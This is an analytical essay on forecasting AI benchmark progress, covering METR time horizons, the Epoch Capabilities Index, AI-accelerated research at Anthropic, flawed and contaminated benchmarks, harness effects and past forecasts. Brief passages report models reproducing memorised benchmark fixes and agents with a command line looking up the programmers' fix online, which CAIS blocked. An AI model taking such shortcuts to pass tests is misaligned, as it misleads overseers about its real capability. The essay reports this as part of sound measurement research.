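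A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers compared the curves on data they had not used for fitting. For the capabilities index, they fitted each curve to data on the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from the real values. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison.

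The two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best across three of the measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Several of the upward curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

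The test also relies on hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. A forecaster who had correctly measured the pace up to that summer would have predicted too little progress for the next two years. The longest predictions in the test covered twelve months, so it doesn't show which curve to trust for a forecast of 2028.

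### The pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index

In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on its index, and the best other models by 6 points. The trend line for reasoning models begins on 12 September 2024, already 4.7 points above the other line. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace. A forecaster should not expect a similar jump every year, but the steeper slope may continue.

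Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the highest score in these data, at 162.5. No model released in the following two months scored higher, although the trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August. This two-point shortfall equals about seven weeks of progress and is within the usual scatter. Extending the line to 1 January 2027 gives 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

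The next table projects two years ahead from 162.5. It also shows the score each pace would give on a test where the best model now solves one problem in fifteen, if that score responds to capability about as strongly as SWE-bench Verified's did. The middle row uses the average pace from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5, which a forecaster would get by ignoring the 2024 break.

| Points a year | Index after two years | Test score after one year | After two years |
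|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 174 | 12% | 20% |
| 11 | 185 | 18% | 41% |
| 14 | 190 | 23% | 55% |

All three paces come from the same index, but after two years the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest.

### A quantity that can keep doubling

Time horizons have no ceiling, so they can keep doubling. METR's 2025 paper on them used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

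Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, or the researchers' estimate if nobody had completed it. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

The doubling time since 2019 is about seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249 days). At an 80% success rate, the doubling time was 213 days, so the choice of success rate affects the horizon much more than how fast it grows.

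In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 is unchanged partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Growth since 2023 looks faster with the enlarged set of tasks. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured pace therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as the models.

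### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it fails, but the best models now fail few of METR's tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

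METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, but the uncertainty was already large. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on Opus 4.6's true horizon. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 214 minutes. If that figure is exact and Opus 4.6's true horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time between them is 104 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 66 hours, the doubling time falls to 43 days, and if it is 5 hours, the doubling time is more than a year.

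In a March post, METR (2026) examines where the uncertainty in its horizon estimates comes from. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few long research tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR had also just corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

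Failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

Errors in estimated task lengths probably exaggerate the longest horizons too. METR thinks about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are disproportionately overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

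Doubling times may be more reliable than the horizons themselves. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and each variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the check kept the same tasks, and when METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the available data.

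Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

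The best models crossed most of this range in 2024. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4o, released in May, had a horizon of about 9 minutes, and o1, released in December, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from an easy stretch of tasks. That would not explain all of the acceleration, since Epoch AI also found an acceleration on two measures that do not use task lengths.

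### Two years at the older and the newer rate

METR's January estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. Over two years, at the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would double 3.7 times and grow 13-fold. At the newer rate of one doubling every 89 days, it would double 8.2 times and grow almost 300-fold.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
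|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 | 70 hours |
| 131 days | 5.6 | 250 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 1,570 hours |

In working time, 70 hours is just under two weeks and 1,570 hours is more than nine months. The choice of doubling time changes the result by a factor of 22. An error in the starting horizon matters much less, since each figure in the last column would only halve if Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long.

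METR made the same comparison in its 2025 paper, starting from o1's 39-minute horizon. With a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

### Reasons to expect the same pace

METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing. The trend also lasted through large changes in how companies build models. When METR used only models from 2023 onwards and excluded its shortest tasks, it got a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period since 2019.

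*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, extends METR's measurements to harder work. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

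For LiveCodeBench Pro, the continued growth is the more relevant finding, because a program can check every answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticizes METR's trend using OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is good evidence against using the trend to forecast the automation of research, but weaker evidence about a programming contest with fixed rules.

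### AI systems that speed up AI research

METR's 2025 paper predicted that AI systems would do a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and that progress would then speed up. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models.

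METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

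The estimate depends on the data and the method. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from every developer gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Epoch AI's public figures give a similar result, but only if the second period ends in June 2026. The best score on its index rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by 18.2 points a year until Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. If the second period instead ends in mid-August, when Claude Fable 5 still held the record, the rise is 14.4 points a year, or 1.1 times the earlier rate.

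Unreleased models account for part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says AI systems may soon improve themselves without human help. The post accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included.

Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also describes METR's reasons why its figure could be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

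If the whole frontier had sped up from 14 to 28 points a year, the score on the test in the earlier table would rise from 6.7% to 55% in one year instead of two. At 1.4 times the recent pace, the score would reach about 35% in one year.

### Limits on computing power, money and data

METR's 2025 paper also gave reasons to expect slower growth. Developers had increased the computing power used to train leading models at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and METR doubted that many more such increases were possible within five years. It expected this limit to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though better algorithms would partly compensate.

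The recent burst could also be temporary. METR thought that using reinforcement learning to train models to act over many steps might have produced easy, one-time gains. A company that uses little of its computing power for this training can increase that amount quickly, but once the training takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. On balance, METR still expected such training to speed up the trend.

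Cost was not yet a tight limit in 2025. More than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what METR would have paid a skilled person to do the same task. Developers could therefore spend much more on each attempt and still pay less than they would for human work.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within twelve months. But it said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

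### Slowing down by choice

Companies may also decide to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing leading models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

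A pause delays the trend but doesn't necessarily change its slope. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would leave the best score on Epoch AI's index about half a point below the trend. Six months would leave it 7 points below, and the test that would otherwise reach 23% after a year would reach only 13%. Because the best score comes from whichever model is ahead, it would fall that far behind only if all the leading companies stopped.

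Delayed releases could slow the growth in published scores even if training continued. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models that METR examined between July and October 2026, and none could set a public record until someone published its results.

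## Whether the scores in a trend are comparable

Comparing an earlier score with a later one can overstate or understate how much the models themselves improved. The test's problems may have changed in between, answers may have leaked into training data, or the later model may have had better software around it. The best available score also depends on which results companies choose to publish.

### Faulty problems

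Some problems have scoring rules that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail that was not in the task description. One task asked for a change to a tool for Python programmers, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not ask for. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests checked fixes for three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

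The engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% error rate applies to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and the best score in November 2025, 80.9%, would already have been close to it.

Faulty problems that lower a test's highest attainable score would change an S-curve forecast a great deal. If the ceiling is 100%, the rise from 33.2% to 80.9% means the odds grew 5.55-fold a year, which gives a one-year forecast of 28% for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier. If the ceiling is 83.6%, the same two scores are 39.7% and 96.8% of what a model could attain. The odds then grew 21-fold a year, and the forecast is 60%. A forecaster who overlooks faulty problems can therefore underestimate how fast models will improve on other tests and overestimate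 how far the faulty test's own score can rise.

Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, above the supposed ceiling of 83.6%, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed problems. A model can pass a flawed problem if it guesses the missing detail or has memorized it from its training data.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then examined it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

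Strict tests and vague instructions lower scores on SWE-bench Pro, while tests that check too little can raise them by letting incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the problems in the public set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find this fault, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. OpenAI does not report the net effect of the faults in SWE-bench Pro on the best score, which rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

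Correcting a test's faults also makes later scores incomparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

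A forecaster who combines the original and corrected FrontierMath scores in one trend will overestimate progress. Epoch AI's adjustment for faulty problems raises the AI co-mathematician's score on the original Tier 4 from 48% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected problems is about 50 points above the published score but only 18 points above the adjusted one. The odds of a correct answer grew 44-fold from the published score but 10-fold from the adjusted score.

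### Contamination

Many companies train their models on code from the public projects that supply SWE-bench's problems. OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the parameter and identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

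Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and leaked details on 31 problems would be enough to produce a rise that large.

To check more widely for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have memorized. A judge model graded the replies, and for the most serious cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

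This method can show that a model has seen a problem, but not how many points the model gained from having seen it. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. Zhang and colleagues compared scores from before and after the 2025 AIME was published. This kind of comparison gives an estimate of the gain, but can't separate memory from general improvement.

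Contamination makes scores rise faster than ability, so a forecast based on the SWE-bench Verified trend is likely to overestimate scores on a test with problems the models haven't seen. SWE-bench Pro seems less affected. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

LiveCodeBench Pro's team collects problems while they are new, but contestants then post solutions that later models can train on. A 2026 model's score on problems from early 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of algorithmic reasoning than its score on problems published after its training ended.

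Most FrontierMath problems are private, but Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This access makes OpenAI's scores harder to compare with its rivals', though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

### The harness

A harness can change a score as much as a new model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two best scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

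In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other condenses a conversation that has grown too long. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other, where it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

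OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect on an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on the two features. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its own products use, because these best match real use. ARC Prize replied that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Either choice is defensible, but all the scores in a trend need to be based on the same one.

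Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW, a technology news site, admits making the same mistake. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% and the odds grew 20-fold, compared with almost 12,000-fold when the harnesses were mixed.

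Differences on SWE-bench Pro are smaller. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran several models with Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and compared the results with developers' published scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
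| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 is 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by the developers' own scores, but 6 points behind with Terminus-2. CAIS also found that models with a command line could look up the programmers' fix in the project's history or on the internet. CAIS blocked both routes but warned that stronger models may find others.

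Developers tend to improve their harnesses over time, so a series of best scores can rise faster than the models improve. Forecasts based on such a series will usually be too high for LiveCodeBench Pro's pass@1, which allows one attempt and no tools. The forecasts will be too low if the early scores came from an elaborate harness and the later ones from a plain one.

### Problem sets that change

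LiveCodeBench Pro's quarterly problem sets limit contamination, but they mean two scores from different dates may come from different problems. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how much this matters on the original LiveCodeBench. They grouped the scores of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 by the month each problem appeared. The models were the same for every month, so only the problems differed.

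The researchers then used each model's score on one month's problems to predict its score on a later month's. The average error was 8.2 percentage points for neighbouring months and 18.7 points for months a year apart. For both figures, they grouped the 28 models into 20 families so that near-identical versions counted only once.

The large differences in the number of problems per month don't explain the result. When Thomas and colleagues used 32 problems from every month, predictions from a year earlier were still about 8 points worse than predictions from the month before. Because models might have memorised older problems, they also ran a test using only problems published after each model's training data ended. In that test, the latest month predicted the next one with a 39% smaller error than the average of all earlier months did.

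An error of 8 points would be larger than the score of 6.7% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The error is probably smaller for scores near zero, because they have less room to vary, but a change of 7 points would look like a doubling.

The study measured only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether a forecast from older problems would be too high or too low. Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings fell in newer contests. If that continues, forecasts from older problems will be too high. An Elo rating corrects for how hard people find a problem, but not for a shift towards problems that are harder for models than for people.

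### Which results become best scores

A best score is the highest of many results, so good luck raises it. Suppose four equally good models each have a one-in-15 chance of solving any hard problem, independently of one another. On a set of 15 problems, there is a 71% chance that at least one model solves two or more and so scores at least 13%, twice the models' true success rate. Testing more models raises the best score further, so a trend in best scores will be steeper if companies test more models each year.

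Companies also decide which scores to publish. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but not the 62.7%. Using the higher score makes a trend too steep if earlier scores came from a less favourable harness. A company can also stop reporting a test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. If that company has the strongest model, the best published score will then lag behind what models can do, and a forecast based on it will be too low.

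Scores also depend on what companies train for. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that the best models reached in 2025. The tasks' topics are public, so a company could train a model for similar tasks, even inadvertently. Forecasts based on a test that companies train for are too high for tests they ignore and too low for tests they are about to start training for. LiveCodeBench Pro scores could jump if companies started training for it, as they did when Ficek and colleagues trained a small model for programming contests.

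### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public data can support forecasts of AI progress. The work began as an attempt to forecast AI capability milestones and became an audit when the data were too incomplete. Costa collected records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, and dated every release, result and correction separately. The systems are a selection, so the audit's percentages do not describe all AI models.

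Only seven systems had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute, which is too few to establish how time horizons depend on training compute. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate.

Costa then tested whether scores on an old version of a benchmark can continue as scores on a new one. The method fits a line to models that took both versions:

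new score = a + b × old score,

with both scores converted to some scale, such as logarithms. If b is 1 on a logarithmic scale, the versions differ by a constant factor and give the same growth rate. If b is greater than 1, growth looks faster on the new version.

For METR's original and enlarged sets of tasks, the slope b was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks would therefore shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137 days without any change in the models, which is close to the 131 days METR found. The slope estimate comes from only seven models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR also moved its tests to different software when it changed the tasks, so the slope combines the effects of both changes.

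Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Six models had scores on both, and the slope depended heavily on the scale.

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit, a conversion similar to the logit | 1.043 |

A doubling trend is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The slope of 1.984 means that when a score on MMLU grows by 10%, the score on MMLU-Pro grows by about 21%, so a growth factor from one test does not apply to the other. But the odds grew at nearly the same rate on both tests, which supports using odds instead of raw scores to apply one test's growth rate to another.

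The support is weak, however. The 95% confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, and six models are enough to reliably detect only a difference in growth rates of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options, so it is not simply a new version of the same test.

METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. METR's results share tasks and methods, so one mistake could affect them all. Costa calculates that the 71 results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equal-sized sources.

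The audit ends with six things a dated forecast should report. The second column of the next table applies them to LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier.

| Costa's requirement | What a forecast for the hard tier would state |
|---|---|
| What the forecast is about | the best pass@1 of any published model on a given date |
| The benchmark's version and its link to earlier ones | which quarter's problems count, and how their difficulty compares with earlier quarters |
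| The model, harness, tools, judge and computing budget | one attempt without tools, and who runs the test |
| The data behind the trend, including gaps | every score used, including the zeros |
| How far the sources depend on each other | whether anyone besides the developer has repeated the result |
| A test on past data, with rules fixed beforehand | how well the method would have predicted earlier quarters |

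The claim that mathematics and SWE-bench scores double every year meets almost none of these requirements, because it does not specify a version, harness or source.

### Whether many tests average out the faults

Forecasters who fit a trend across many tests, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index, can reply that the faults of single tests largely cancel out. A fault that affects old and new models equally also has little effect on a growth rate. The FrontierMath corrections are consistent with this, since they raised scores but left the ranking much the same. On Epoch AI's podcast, the benchmark developer Tom Adamczewski says that flawed benchmarks still provide information and that people would be much worse off without any.

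The strength of the reply depends on whether the tests' errors are related. If the error on each test has a standard deviation of s and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average over n tests has a standard deviation of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 25 tests have errors of 10 points each and the errors are uncorrelated, the average score is off by about 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about 5 points, and adding more tests barely reduces the error.

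Several of the faults are probably related. More than one benchmark takes its problems from public code that companies train on, and a better harness can raise scores on every test with long tasks. Companies also have a reason to publish their best result on each test.

Averaging scores across many tests does not remove an error that consistently inflates newer models' scores more than older ones'. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so the original error had made the trend too steep. If contamination and better harnesses also inflate scores in this way, a trend averaged across many tests will be too steep.

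Even a perfect average measures only the models' general capability. A forecaster still has to convert that capability into a score on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a small set of problems where any faulty problems or differences in the harness affect the result in full.

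## How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Forecasters have been predicting benchmark scores for several years, and many of their target dates have passed. Some forecasts are statistical, meaning a researcher fitted a formula to past data and used it to calculate a future score. Others come from human judgement, which may or may not take a trend into account.

Researchers can also backtest a statistical method by giving it only the data available at a past date. They can't do this with human forecasters, who already know what happened.

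### Six statistical methods

Erdil and Sevilla believed their *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) was the first article on forecasting machine-learning benchmarks. They modelled the improvements between successive records as shrinking along a power law. The model predicted records better than a baseline that assumed no improvement, and it implied that sudden large gains were unlikely but possible.

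David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to the computing power used in training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites Owen's paper in support of logistic curves. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict performance over many tasks combined but not on individual tasks. This is discouraging for forecasts of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier, because that tier is a small set of similar problems.

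Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the best score at a given date instead of the average model's score. They compared six methods, each of which starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two of the methods fit an S-curve directly:

score = σ(ax + b),

where x is the date or the logarithm of the compute. The other four first predict a measure of capability, z, and then convert it into a score:

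z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f).

For z, the researchers used either the first principal component of the model's benchmark scores or its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where users pick the better of two models' answers, so its ratings are unrelated to Codeforces ratings.

Suppose the best Arena rating is 1300 and rises by 120 points a year. Suppose also that models rated 1300 score 50% on some test, and that each extra rating point adds 0.01 to the logit of the score. In a year the best rating would be 1420, the logit would be 1.2, and the forecast score would be σ(1.2), or 77%.

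The researchers fitted the straight line only to record-setting models. They fitted the S-curve to all models because they expected the same relationship between capability and score in strong and weak models.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks, including level 5 of MATH. The models were sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the record scores in the second, then fitted to the first two groups and used to predict the third, and so on. The next table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

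| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting the principal component from the date, and then the score from that component, reduced the error by about a third compared with predicting the score from the date alone. This supports forecasting through a common capability scale. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts. All six methods use S-curves, so the backtest does not show how well a doubling trend would have predicted the scores.

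### Statistical forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. The Elo method had come second in the backtest, but they used it because almost every leading model had an Arena rating.

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made a low and a high forecast. The low one used only results from their own simple harness, which gave models a command line, Python and a file editor. The high one also used the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The high forecast is the one to compare with later best scores.

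That forecast was 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench it was 66%, and the result was 82%.

The third benchmark was RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts. The forecast was 0.73 and the result was 1.13, but the forecast assumed little tuning of the agent. METR, which supplied the scores, had not put much effort into getting the best out of the models, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecast might be too low. According to Epoch AI, the result covers only five of the seven problems.

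The researchers also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, with the better harnesses, to reach 90% around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Both results fell inside the intervals, since RE-Bench scores passed 1 by the end of 2025 and Claude Fable 5 had passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2026. However, the RE-Bench interval covered almost eight years, so the result was likely to fall inside it.

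### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

The best-known test of human forecasts began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

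When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals.

Almost all of the rise in MATH scores came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If it had appeared a day later, the MATH forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

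MATH is a useful case for comparing a doubling trend with an S-curve because its scores started at about 7%, as did those on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier. In the next table, both projections start from 6.9% in mid-August 2021, and the S-curve uses the growth rate of SWE-bench Verified scores.

| Date | Contest forecast made in 2021 | Score doubles each year | Odds grow 5.55-fold each year | Best score |
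|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 13% | 25% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 25% | 65% | 69.6% |
| End of 2024 | | 72% | 96% | 94.8% |

The contest forecast for June 2022 matched a yearly doubling, though nothing shows that the forecasters calculated it that way. The doubling trend was too low on all three dates. The S-curve also failed to predict Minerva's jump but was close afterwards.

But nobody in 2021 could have known the growth rate of SWE-bench Verified. If a forecaster had assumed that the odds would triple each year, the S-curve would have given 37% for June 2023.

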